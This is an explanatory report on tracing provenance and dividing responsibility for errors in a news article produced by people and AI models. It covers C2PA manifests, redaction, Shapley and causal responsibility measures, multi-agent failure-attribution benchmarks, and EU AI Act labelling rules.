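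Even if every hidden character reaches the email, the check may fail. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification (2026) requires the hidden block to be at the exact position given in the manifest. If the sender types "Have you seen this?" above the article, the block moves, and a validator that checks the whole email will reject it even though the article hasn't changed. Someone who copies only the summary will probably not copy the block. If they copy part of it, the validator must reject the manifest and should, where possible, report that the text looks like a fragment of a larger signed work.

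### Can the records be joined?

Ben could answer most of the questions in the table by linking three of the records. Every C2PA manifest has a unique identifier, and so does every revision in a version control system. If the newspaper stores both in its PROV graph, Ben can follow the error back:

1. The manifest on the published article gives him an identifier.
2. The identifier leads to the published version in the PROV graph.
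3. The graph leads back to Model B's edit and the person who ran it.
4. The revision identifier for that edit leads to the changed lines, where he can see that "up to" has gone.

The resident can complete only the first step, because the graph and the revisions are inside the newspaper.

Translating one record into another is harder than linking them. Much of a manifest has a rough equivalent in PROV: a version of the file is an entity, an action is an activity, and the editing program is a software agent. PROV's delegation fits less well in a manifest. An identity assertion can connect Ana or the newspaper to the work, but it doesn't record that Model B made a particular edit on Ana's behalf. The manifest's signature also doesn't cover a PROV copy, so someone would have to sign the copy separately.

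The newspaper could instead put the PROV graph inside the manifest. Developers can define their own assertions and include data in other formats, such as JSON-LD (C2PA, 2025), which can hold a PROV graph. The signature would then protect the graph, which would travel with the file. However, other companies' software might not be able to display it.

Adjudon's commercial record-keeping service supports both standards but keeps them separate. Its documentation, *Provenance (C2PA + PROV-O)*, describes one function for signed C2PA manifests and another for PROV exports. It explains that C2PA is for checking whether a particular file has a verifiable history, and PROV is for recording what happened during a process.

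Little evidence shows that joined records work from end to end. Wang and colleagues catalogued benchmarks for tracing AI agents and found none that tests a complete provenance chain. They also give a reason to keep the fullest record and derive simpler ones from it. Different runs of an AI agent can leave identical links between evidence and claims, so nobody can reconstruct a run from those links alone. For the same reason, the newspaper could extract the lineage of "40" from a detailed PROV graph but couldn't recover Ben's approval from the lineage.

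### From the newsroom to a partner's website

Suppose a regional news site has an agreement to republish the newspaper's work, and takes only the 50-word summary of the flood article for its front page. The newsroom's log records all seven steps, including the prompts, the drafts and the time of Ben's approval, and shows that the summary came later.

Information is first lost when the newspaper exports the article. In its implementation guidance, C2PA recommends creating manifests as infrequently as possible, and only at significant moments such as an export. Signing takes work and may need online services, and a file with fewer manifests is easier to validate. The seven steps might therefore become one manifest with a short list of actions, some of them marked as AI. Ben's approval and the wording before Model B's edit stay in the log.

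The regional site then cuts everything except the summary and signs its own manifest. The text no longer matches the newspaper's hash, but if the site's software lists the newspaper's article as an ingredient, readers can still trace the summary back to it. The site might instead replace the old history entirely. C2PA's guidance generally advises against this but accepts that a publisher may want to remove all details of an image's capture and editing and "leave only their own publishing information". If the site treated the summary that way, its readers would learn who published the text but not that a model wrote it.

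In either case, the site's editor may never learn that nobody read the summary before publication. C2PA's optional oversight level could have included a hint of this. Otherwise, only the newspaper's log records it, and the editor would have to ring Ben to find out.

Armstrong (2025), in *Building Trust in the AI Era*, describes similar losses in tests with photographs at the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada. Content credentials often lost information or failed verification after the photographs passed through the broadcaster's image storage system or were published on the web. Delivery networks, which send copies of a website's files to readers, often removed the credentials when they resized a picture. An outside tool the broadcaster tried had problems with overwriting earlier credentials, and its own records lacked the creation date and any disclosure of AI edits.

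In one of Armstrong's examples, staff edited a picture with Adobe's AI tool Firefly and the credential survived, but verification sometimes showed "Other edits" instead of "Firefly edits", which hid the use of AI. Armstrong gives no failure rates, and the results may not describe the broadcaster's current setup because it was planning to replace its storage and publishing systems. They still show that a history can pass every technical check and omit what a reader most wants to know, such as whether AI was used.

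Some trials have recorded only the start and end of the chain. TVBEurope's *Power to the people* describes a project in which the BBC, Sony and other companies added credentials when a camera recorded a video and again at publication. This is practical, and it protects both ends. But for the flood article, it would authenticate Ana's recording and the published text while leaving out steps 2 to 6, including step 5, where Model B dropped "up to".

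Publishers can prevent some of the later losses by signing again whenever a file changes. IPTC's *How can a media organisation implement Media Provenance and C2PA?* advises that any software resizing or converting media for distribution should also sign the result. The BBC avoided this work in its first trial, which covered only a few stories.

A newsroom can also repair a break in the record. C2PA's guidance describes a fictional broadcaster, Acme, with some older systems that can't handle credentials. When a video comes out of them without its manifest, Acme uses a watermark to recover the manifest and attaches it to the video as an ingredient. Acme also discloses in the new manifest that the history was disconnected and later retrieved. Viewers then know there was a gap and who had the video during it, but not what happened to it in that time.

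*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) also favours combining watermarks with manifests, because no single method is likely to preserve a complete history. The combination suits pictures and video better than the flood article's summary, which may be too short to hold a watermark.

### What can a reader check after a redaction?

A full record of the flood article could harm people who helped make it. If Ana pasted notes into her prompt to Model A that named a council engineer who spoke to her in confidence, anyone with the prompt would have the engineer's name. Drafts might reveal allegations that the newspaper couldn't confirm, and the times of edits could reveal which staff were slow or working at night.

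C2PA lets the newspaper *redact* an assertion, meaning remove it from an earlier manifest. If the prompt is in an ingredient assertion, the newspaper can delete that assertion and add an *update manifest*, which changes the record without changing the article. The new claim must list the removed assertion's address, which includes the assertion's type. C2PA also strongly recommends recording the redaction as an action. In the sample code in Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.83.0*, documentation for a programming library, this action gives the presence of personal information as the reason.

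After the redaction, readers can still verify that the article matches its hash, that the signatures are valid, and that someone removed an ingredient. They can also see the list of edits, because the specification forbids redacting the actions or the hash of the content. But they can't check whether the redaction was justified. The removed prompt might have named a confidential source, or it might have asked Model A to make the flood sound worse.

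Awan and Collomosse (2026), in *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, explain that the hash of a redacted assertion stays in the signed claim. If the newspaper later showed an auditor the original prompt in confidence, the auditor could check that its hash matched the one in the claim. The specification also allows software to add random data before hashing, which makes it much harder for outsiders to identify a short text by hashing likely guesses.

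Redaction can fail in ways an editor might not expect. C2PA's guidance recommends adding a plain description to any vague action, such as "edited". If Ana writes "removed engineer's name, see notes from Tuesday" in that description, it becomes part of the list of actions, which the newspaper can't redact later. A reader who uses a watermark to recover the manifest may also find an earlier one that still contains the deleted information, so the newspaper would have to redact or restrict the stored copies too.

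Explaining a redaction can reveal something. Avid (2025), which makes newsroom software, proposes attaching a short note to every removal, such as "GPS removed to protect a source." Without a note, readers may suspect a cover-up, but in a small council the GPS note would start a search for the source. C2PA suggests a safer arrangement for privacy, with a detailed manifest for internal use and a redacted one for the public. Wang and colleagues note that deleting information protects people but can remove exactly what an auditor needs.

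For some facts, Awan and Collomosse propose a compromise called *soft redaction*. It replaces a hidden value with a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that the value meets some condition without revealing the value. Suppose Omar took his flood photograph from the home of a resident who wants to stay anonymous. The newspaper could remove the coordinates and attach a proof that the camera was within 5 kilometres of the town hall. In city-scale tests, the method's approximation was off by no more than 36 metres 99% of the time.

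The proof covers only the location that the camera recorded and signed. It wouldn't work for pictures from the Pixel 10 Pro that Golaszewski and colleagues tested, because that phone left the location outside the protected data. It also doesn't suit a prompt, because "this text doesn't identify anyone" isn't a simple numerical condition like a distance.

### What does a full record cost?

Awan and Collomosse tested their location proofs on a laptop, using 100 randomly generated manifests. Making a proof took 0.64 seconds on average, and checking it took 0.22 seconds. Each proof took up 768 bytes, which is negligible next to a photograph but would be more than twice the size of the flood article's summary, about 300 bytes of plain text. C2PA allows software to compress manifests for small files.

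Those figures cover one proof, not the whole system of logs, drafts and signatures. The nearest earlier measurement is Buneman, Chapman and Cheney's test of their much simpler editing log. Neither study measured staff time, which may matter more to a local newspaper. Armstrong reports that many steps at CBC/Radio-Canada were still manual and took significant effort, but doesn't say how many hours they took. The broadcaster hopes to automate the work and is aiming to reduce the number of points at which someone has to sign again. Fewer signatures would save time, but more editing would then happen between one manifest and the next.

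## Can blame for an error be divided among the agents in a chain?

The simplest way to decide who caused an error in the flood article is the *but-for test*, under which an agent is a cause if the error would not have occurred without that agent's action.

The sentence that lost "up to" in the body of the article would have been right if Model B had left it alone. Ana would probably have restored the words if she had reread the text after Model B's edit. If Ben had refused his approval, no reader would have seen the mistake. Model B's change, Ana's failure to recheck and Ben's approval all pass the test, so it gives no way to rank them. The official's interview passes too, since without it there would have been no figure to get wrong.

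The test has the opposite problem when an error could have reached readers by two routes. Suppose the newspaper lets either of two editors, Ben and Carla, release an article, and both release the one containing Model B's error. The article would have been published even if only one of them had released it, so neither editor passes the test, although at least one of them had to release it.

### Degrees of responsibility and Shapley shares

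In 2004, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure for cases like this. They allow some hypothetical changes before applying the but-for test. If *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before an agent's action becomes decisive, the agent's *degree of responsibility* is

1 / (k + 1).

The degree is 0 if the action wasn't a cause. In one of their examples, a candidate wins an election 11–0. Five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of 1.

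In the newspaper's case, Model B's edit is decisive as things stand, so its degree is 1. Ben's click would be decisive with one change, if Carla didn't release the article, so his degree is 1/2. Carla's is also 1/2.

Another method comes from game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in the 1950s to divide a group's winnings among its members. As Livshits, Bertossi and colleagues (2019), in *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering*, explain, the members join one at a time in random order, and each member's share is the average difference that their arrival makes. Here the published error needs Model B and at least one editor, and the three agents can join in six orders:

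| Order of joining | Whose arrival completes the error |
|---|---|
| Model B, Ben, Carla | Ben |
| Model B, Carla, Ben | Carla |
| Ben, Model B, Carla | Model B |
| Ben, Carla, Model B | Model B |
| Carla, Model B, Ben | Model B |
| Carla, Ben, Model B | Model B |

Model B completes the error in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3. Ben and Carla each complete it in one, so each gets 1/6.

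The Shapley shares add up to 1 because exactly one agent completes the error in each order. The degrees add up to 2 here, but in other cases the total could be almost anything. In the 6–5 election, the winning voters' degrees add up to 6. Each degree is calculated from a separate hypothetical, so a high degree for Model B doesn't lower Ben's. A degree of 1/2 therefore doesn't mean that Ben is responsible for half the error.

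Both methods score the three agents in the original flood article equally. Model B, Ana and Ben were all necessary, so each has a degree of 1 and a Shapley share of 1/3. The scores differ between agents only when some agents could have stood in for others, as the two editors could.

Even when every agent is necessary, the Shapley shares depend on how many agents there were. If a candidate wins 1–0, the one decisive voter has a degree of responsibility and a Shapley share of 1. If the candidate wins 100–99, each of the 100 supporters still has a degree of 1, but a share of only 1/100 when the other side's votes are treated as fixed. Chockler and Halpern cite these two elections as a reason to look for a more refined measure, and mention work on one that uses Shapley's method.

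There is some evidence that the simpler measure matches how people judge. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review, describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado on responsibility within groups, in which Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted participants' judgements more accurately than the plain but-for test did. The measure therefore describes people's intuitions reasonably well, though those intuitions may be unfair.

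### Responsibility of database inputs

The two-editor case has the same form as the Mill Lane claim, which depended on the interview (s1) and either of two damage tables (s2 or s3). The interview therefore has a degree of 1 and a Shapley share of 2/3, while each damage table has a degree of 1/2 and a share of 1/6.

*The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers* (Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2010) applied the degree of responsibility to database rows. There, *k* is the smallest number of other rows one would have to delete before the result depended on the row in question.

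Their example is a search of a film database for every genre in which a director named Burton has worked. The user has Tim Burton in mind, who is known for dark fantasy, and is surprised to see "Musical" in the results. Ten rows for films and directors lie behind that answer. These are some of their scores:

| Row | Rows to delete first | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| *Sweeney Todd*, a film by Tim Burton | the directors David Burton and Humphrey Burton | 1/3 |
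| Humphrey Burton, a director | the directors David Burton and Tim Burton | 1/3 |
| *Manon Lescaut*, a film by Humphrey Burton | David Burton, Tim Burton and two other films by Humphrey Burton | 1/5 |

The high scores for three different directors show that the search was ambiguous. Humphrey Burton scores higher than any of his films, which is helpful because the user needs to know that he exists more than they need to know what he directed. A plain list of the ten rows would have contained the same facts in no particular order. For "Music", another surprising genre, the list would have had 127 rows.

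The user has to decide beforehand which rows can count as causes. Meliou and colleagues treated films and directors as possible causes and assumed that the rows assigning genres to films were correct. If one of those rows had wrongly listed *Flight* as a musical, they would have assigned the blame to the film or its director. A user who suspected the genre table could include it and would get different scores.

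A degree of responsibility works best for results that are either present or absent. Livshits and colleagues turned to Shapley's method partly because it also works for totals. In their example, four papers have 40 citations between them:

| Author | Papers | Share of the 40 citations |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | two of her own, with 18 and 2 citations | 20 |
| Cathy | one of her own with 12, and a third of one with 8 | 14⅔ |
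| Bob | a third of the paper with 8 | 2⅔ |
| David | a third of the paper with 8 | 2⅔ |

Removing Bob alone wouldn't change the total, because Cathy and David would still bring in their joint paper's eight citations. Removing David alone wouldn't change it either. A but-for test would therefore give Bob and David no credit, whereas Shapley's method divides the eight citations equally among all three.

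Livshits and colleagues also discuss a third measure, the *causal effect*, which is how much an input raises the chance of the result when a coin toss decides whether each of the other inputs is present. For Model B, Ben and Carla it gives 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to 5/4. All three measures put Model B first, but it is twice as responsible as Ben by one, three times by the causal effect, and four times by Shapley's method. Livshits and colleagues prefer Shapley's method for its mathematical properties and wide use, but acknowledge that nobody has yet established which measure is right for this purpose.

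Calculating the numbers can also be difficult. Meliou and colleagues found a fast way to identify all the causes of a result for a common class of queries, but for some of those queries, calculating the degrees of responsibility is too slow on large databases. Exact Shapley shares are similarly slow to calculate, although randomly sampling the orders gives good estimates.

### Which AI agent made the task fail?

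Databases follow fixed rules, so software can work out what would happen without a given row. But when several AI agents fail at a shared task, developers usually have only a log of what each one did. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark, Who&When, to test whether language models can identify the agent responsible from such logs. Its 184 failed runs, drawn from 127 systems, are each labelled with the agent and step that caused the failure.

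The labels identify the *decisive error*, a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success if everything before it stayed the same and the later steps adapted. This is a but-for test, with ties going to the earliest mistake. In the body of the flood article, the decisive error is Model B's edit, which came before Ben's approval. The tie-break ensures a single answer, but coming first doesn't make a mistake more important.

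Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, which they settled by discussion. Language models did much worse. The best method for naming the agent, which gave GPT-4o the whole log at once, was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for finding the step, which showed the model one step at a time, was right 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, accuracy at finding the step fell almost to zero.

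Part of the problem was that the Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it had been given to read. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this makes at least 21% of the failures in Who&When impossible to attribute reliably. The paper's own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with full prompts, inputs, tool records and a working copy of the system. With all the written records, average accuracy was 65.9% for identifying the agent at fault and 30.3% for identifying the step. Without the inputs and the description of the system, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. Letting the investigating model rerun parts of the task raised accuracy for the step to 33.3% but barely improved it for the agent.

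TraceElephant also defines the decisive step differently, as the point at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, that agent gets the blame. In the flood article, that would be Ben, assuming his job included checking Model B's edits. Applying Who&When and TraceElephant to the same article could therefore lead to different answers, even if everyone agreed on what had happened.

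Experts disagree even when they use the same instructions. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark, MP-Bench, for which three experts independently marked every step they thought had led to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. The researchers argue that several attributions of one failure can be defensible. For instance, one expert may think that an agent should have searched the web first, while another thinks that writing code was a sensible start.

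Some of those lone marks may be mistakes, because the experts didn't have to reach agreement afterwards. But the experts explained each mark, so readers can judge their reasoning. MP-Bench also scores models on how well they rank the steps, and a model gets the most credit when the steps marked by all three experts are near the top of its ranking. By this standard, the models did far better than chance, which suggests that some of the "wrong" answers on Who&When were reasonable.

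### How good are the latest scores?

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) reports the highest scores. In its method, a language model works out which steps used information from earlier ones, marks the steps that may have gone wrong, traces the effects of each, and then picks the decisive error. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of popular films, a second agent left out *Demon Slayer* when comparing two such lists, and a later step gave the answer as five shared films instead of six. DeFA traced the wrong answer to the second agent because the retrieved table was correct.

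| Benchmark and method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best original methods (2025) | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant, full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, full records and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When, DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Part of the improvement on Who&When comes from better models. The original step-by-step method found the right step 27.2% of the time when it used the same model as DeFA.

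The benchmark in the last row, described in *Who&When Pro* (2026), consists of 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps a run only if the inserted error turned success into failure. We therefore know which step was faulty, and that it made the difference, without relying on experts' opinions. DeFA's scores are for 300 selected text-based runs, only 89 of which count towards the score for the agent.

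But an inserted error may be easier to spot than a natural one. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) trained a simple classifier that sees only one step's reasoning at a time. In the two Who&When Pro systems that record reasoning, it found the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs. In one of them, the reasoning stops after the inserted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time. DeFA's step score of 80.3% includes runs from both systems, so it may overstate how well DeFA would do on failures that nobody planted.

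A different flaw in the Who&When labels is that they cannot name the experiment's own script as the source of an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that 26 of the benchmark's 58 runs from one hand-built system crashed after the model provider's content filter rejected a request. In 25 of those runs, the script then printed a final answer that no agent had produced, yet the benchmark blames an agent in all 25. Some of those agents may have made real mistakes earlier, but a method that correctly blamed the script would be scored lower.

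### Which steps are on the list?

Before dividing blame, someone has to decide which people, agents and conditions could be at fault. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises developers to rule out faults in the test and its surroundings before blaming an agent, for example by running the same work in a different environment to see whether the failure recurs. For the flood article, the possible causes might include the newspaper's decision to publish summaries unread, which passes the but-for test for the false sentence about flooded homes even though it was nobody's step in the chain.

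Even the way a log divides up the work can change the shares. Suppose the newspaper's software records Model B's edit as two steps, one for proposing the change and one for applying it. The error requires both steps and at least one of the two editors. Shapley's method now gives each of Model B's steps 5/12 and each editor 1/12. Model B's total has risen from 2/3 to 5/6 and each editor's share has halved, although everyone did the same things. The degrees of responsibility don't change in this case, but splitting the work in another way can change them too.

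Suppose Ben clicked "release" two seconds before Carla, and the software ignored her click. If the analysis includes only who clicked, each editor's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If it also includes whose click released the article, Ben's degree is 1 and Carla's is 0. Chockler and Halpern get the same figures for two people who throw rocks at a bottle, where one rock arrives first.

Ben's degree of 1 depends on an odd hypothetical in which he doesn't click, Carla does, and the software still ignores her. Chockler and Halpern let the analyst exclude unreasonable hypotheticals. If the analyst excludes this one, Ben's degree returns to 1/2 and Carla's remains 0. His degree thus depends on which hypotheticals the analyst judges worth considering.

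The same difficulty is greater when someone fails to act. Ana's failure to recheck the text counts as a cause only by comparison with what would have happened if she had rechecked it. The newspaper's sports reporter didn't recheck it either, and would also have prevented the error by doing so. Ana belongs on the list and the sports reporter doesn't because people expect reporters to check their own articles. At a newspaper where reporters never see the edited version, that expectation would be unfair, and the blame might fall on whoever designed the process.

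Often a failure cannot be traced to a single step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that replay could verify a decisive step in 0% to 87.4% of failures, depending on the benchmark. In another benchmark, TRAIL, 81.1% of 143 logs had more than one marked error, with an average of about four.

### Is a rerun a fair comparison?

Many of these labels come from someone reading a log. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that a reader can't distinguish a step that caused a failure from one that merely occurred in the same run. They want researchers to restore the system to its state just before the suspected cause, change only that cause, and let it continue.

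A language model may give a different answer each time, so one rerun is weak evidence. Suppose the newspaper gives Model B the same paragraph ten times, and Model B drops "up to" in three of them. A newspaper deciding whether to use an editing tool at all needs to compare the edit with no edit, and without the edit the error would not have occurred. If it wants to know whether it was unlucky, it needs to compare the edit with another attempt by Model B, which would have avoided the error seven times out of ten.

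In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) repeats a step many times and measures how often the failure recurs. Repeating an early step also repeats every random step after it, which complicates the measurement. Suppose a failure occurs only when two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time. Rerunning from the first step reproduces the failure 9% of the time, because both steps must go wrong again, so the apparent effect is 91 percentage points. Rerunning only the second step reproduces the failure 30% of the time, an effect of 70 points. The two effects add up to 161 points, far more than the 91 points to be explained.

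Shapley's method again avoids the double counting. In Shah's test of this case, the two steps received 0.44 and 0.45, each close to half of 0.91. Because the test used a small artificial model with a known answer, it shows that the arithmetic works but doesn't show that the method would succeed in a newsroom.

Shah also offers a way to name one step, by picking the last one at which trying again still makes a clear difference. In this example, that is the second step. Under Who&When's definition, it would be the first, because that is the earliest error whose correction would have prevented the failure. Both steps were equally necessary, so which one is named depends entirely on the rule used.

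The number of corrections tried can also affect whether a step is blamed. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model propose several corrections to a step, and counts the step as responsible if any of them makes the run succeed. If each correction had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, the step would be counted as responsible 10% of the time with one attempt and about 65% with ten. A developer could make almost any step look responsible by trying enough corrections.

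Restoring the earlier state is also harder than it sounds. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 snapshots of a test environment whose tools failed at random, and restarted five copies from each. Copies from the same snapshot always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

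That experiment involved no language models, and the final results were the same despite the differences along the way, so it isn't clear how often such mismatches would lead someone to blame the wrong agent. The experiment does show that agreement among copies is poor evidence that they match the original. Companies' hosted models add another source of variation. Shah notes that they can give different answers even with their randomness setting at zero. Ben's step can't be repeated under the same conditions either, because he would now read the paragraph knowing that it contains a mistake.

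### Responsibility without fault

Chockler and Halpern deliberately left an agent's intentions and what else it could have done out of their measure, so a degree of 1 for Model B doesn't mean that Model B, or anyone who chose to use it, did something wrong. The official who gave the interview can have the same degree as an editor who noticed the error and published it anyway.

Chockler and Halpern propose a separate number, the *degree of blame*, that depends on what someone believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

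Suppose Ben thought that Model B introduced a factual error in one article out of 50, and knew that Carla would release the article whatever he did. His degree of responsibility would be 1/2 if there was an error and 0 if there wasn't, so his degree of blame is 1/50 × 1/2, or 1/100. If the newspaper had warned him that the true rate was one in five, and he hadn't read the warning, his degree of blame calculated from that rate would be 1/10. Chockler and Halpern's formula works with either rate. Which one to use depends on whether Ben should have read the warning, which is a question of moral or legal fault.

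## What do labelling rules require of mixed content?

Labelling laws regulate what readers and their software can find out about a work. They mostly leave aside questions of fault, such as whether Ben should have read the warning. The European Union's rules are the most relevant here because they explicitly cover mixed content. They come from Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and began to apply on 2 August 2026.

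### A mark for machines and a label for people

Article 50 gives providers and deployers separate duties. A *provider*, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, must mark the system's output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated or manipulated. A *deployer*, which uses an AI system professionally, must tell people when AI has generated or manipulated a deepfake or a text that informs the public on matters of public interest. People must be able to notice this disclosure without a special tool. In the flood article, the companies behind the four models are providers and the newspaper is a deployer.

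The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) explain these duties most fully. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission wrote the guidelines to help the authorities that enforce it.

Under the guidelines, content that mixes human and AI material counts as synthetic if an AI generated or manipulated it beyond "standard editing", with no minimum percentage. Model B's output can therefore need a mark even though Ana wrote two-thirds of the words it reworked. This is close to the any-touch rule, except that it exempts minor edits.

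The mark doesn't need to contain much information. Providers may use a full provenance chain to comply, but they don't have to keep one. The European Commission says that marking concerns how content came about, not who created it, and that providers shouldn't process information about the creator for this purpose. The resident can therefore learn from a mark that AI had a part in the article, but not which person at the newspaper to ask about it.

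The rules for live conversations require a disclosure that published summaries don't need. An AI agent that deals directly with people has to disclose whom it is acting for, the relationship that PROV's delegation link records. If an AI agent answered the resident's complaint, it would have to disclose that it was acting for the newspaper.

The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) fills in the technical details of the labelling rules. It encourages providers to record the AI system's name, the company, the time and the type of edit, such as removing an object. It also recommends combining several edits into a single marker to limit complexity, so a reader may not learn which edit came first.

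Companies that sign the Code also commit to keeping existing metadata marks when their systems process a marked file, as far as technically feasible. They have to prohibit customers from deliberately removing these marks. Platforms that only distribute the file have no duty under Article 50 to preserve marks, though the Commission encourages them to do so.

### Where does standard editing end?

The European Commission defines standard editing as preparing existing content for publication, for example by correcting its grammar or format. Editing goes further when it materially changes the content's meaning, style or intent. A second exemption covers systems that don't substantially alter what the user gave them. The guidelines list examples for both exemptions together:

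| No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|
| correcting grammar and spelling | rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
| translating a text | summarising a text |
| transcribing a conversation | imitating a particular person's voice |
| removing dust spots or red-eye | removing or adding people or objects in a way that changes the meaning |
| colouring a black-and-white picture | changing a person's skin colour |
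| minor colour corrections | extreme darkening that changes the message |

A rule like this would have spared the photographer who triggered Meta's label in 2024 by removing a dust speck. It would also put Model B's deletion of "up to" in the right-hand column, because the deletion changes the meaning.

The test is hard to apply because the Commission calls for a case-by-case assessment, but an editing tool has to determine whether to mark its output as soon as it produces it. A tool that drops "up to" has presumably failed to detect that the cut changes the meaning, so it would also fail to mark the result. Providers may find it easier to mark everything, as Anthropic does when Claude translates or proofreads a text, but that would put marks on a lot of work that the law exempts.

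The guidelines are unclear about translation. They list it as a minor alteration that needs no mark, but they also give a translated article as an example of text that doesn't need the visible label because a person reviewed it. The second example would be unnecessary if translations never needed a label. A newspaper that publishes unreviewed machine translations without a label therefore can't be sure it is following the rules.

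Some outputs fall outside the marking rule, including image captions, messages that pass only between machines, and source code, even with comments in ordinary language. Mei's flood-alert program therefore needs no mark. In closed workflows for making films, games or advertisements, providers have to mark only the final output. If one model generates a background and another blends it into a scene, the intermediate picture needs no mark, and the finished file may show only that AI was involved somewhere.

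### Who has to attach the label?

The deployer is whoever takes responsibility for deciding to use an AI system and for how it is used, even without technical control over it. In the flood article, the deployer is the newspaper. Ana and Ben are not separate deployers, because employees acting under a company's instructions and control don't count as deployers.

The European Commission applies the same idea to longer chains:

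| Situation | Who is the deployer? |
|---|---|
| A freelancer operates the AI system for the newspaper, under its responsibility and control | the newspaper |
| A company orders an advertisement and leaves decisions about AI to its agency | not the company |
| A platform or broadcaster only distributes what others made | not the platform or broadcaster |
| A company builds its own image generator and makes deepfakes with it | the company, which is also the provider |
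| A private person makes a deepfake for purely personal, non-professional use | nobody |

The case is harder when a freelancer secretly drafts an article with a chatbot. The newspaper did not decide to use AI, so the definition seems to apply to the freelancer, who is working professionally. But the newspaper publishes the text and may not know that it needs a label.

Republishing creates a similar gap. The regional site that puts the flood article's summary on its front page only distributes it, so Article 50 doesn't require the site to label it. The duty stays with the newspaper, which should take proportionate steps to keep its label visible, for example through its contract with the site. If the site drops the label anyway, the newspaper may have a claim under the contract, but the site's readers still see an unlabelled summary.

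The exemption for private individuals is the largest gap. A yes-or-no label works best for content like a wholly synthetic video of a collapsing bridge, but someone who makes one in a purely personal capacity and posts it on social media doesn't have to label it. The provider still has to mark the file, and a platform could use that mark to add a label.

Another law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent labels on deceptive media among the measures the largest platforms may take against serious risks. The labelling measure applies whatever tool someone used, so it could also cover a clip like the looped video of President Biden, which involved no AI.

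### When is an edited photograph a deepfake?

The AI Act defines "deepfake" more broadly than everyday usage does. The term covers any image, audio or video that AI generated or manipulated, that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events, and that would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Content can meet this definition regardless of the deployer's intentions. The European Commission reads "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist, so an invented street under water can qualify, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not.

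Whether Omar's photograph needs a label depends on whether removing the tree affects how viewers judge the scene. The guidelines treat removing a passer-by as an edit that may be insignificant. They are stricter about journalism, where substantial AI changes to a background, beyond normal editorial practice, may damage a picture's authenticity. The photograph would probably need a label if the removed tree had fallen on someone's roof, but probably not if it was an ordinary tree on the skyline.

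Art and satire get a lighter rule. For example, a film with an actor who has been digitally made to look younger can disclose this in the credits, so that an icon doesn't spoil the picture. But the work has to be *evidently* artistic, creative, satirical or fictional, and a work that also informs has to follow the ordinary rule. This is hard on satirists who imitate news broadcasts, because a more convincing imitation is less likely to qualify.

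### When does an editor's review remove the label?

Text on matters of public interest needs no visible label if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. This exception does not cover deepfakes, even those an editor has carefully reviewed.

The European Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the text's substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Fact-checking is the minimum. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text based on its substance, and uses that power in practice. A spelling check, a quick approval or a review by another AI system isn't enough.

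The law therefore follows something like the last-substantive-hand rule for text, and the label on the flood article's body again depends on how closely Ben read it. The missing "up to" is some evidence that he didn't read it closely, since checking the figure against Ana's notes would probably have revealed the omission, but a careful editor can still miss two words.

The order of the steps also matters, because any substantive AI change after an editor has signed off cancels the exception. If the newspaper had run Model B after Ben's approval, the body would have needed a label, even if he had spent an hour checking it.

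Ben's review can't exempt the summary from labelling, because Model C wrote the summary afterwards and nobody read it. The Commission's examples of text that needs a label include an almost identical case, in which a newspaper's website carries an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision. The body may keep its exemption, since Model C left it unchanged. Bontcheva and colleagues allow a publisher to label only the AI-generated part of a text, so the newspaper could put the label beside the summary alone.

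The two duties can lead to very different results for the same material:

| Item | Machine-readable mark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript of Ana's interview | not required | not required, because it wasn't published |
| Model A's 600-word draft | required | not required before publication |
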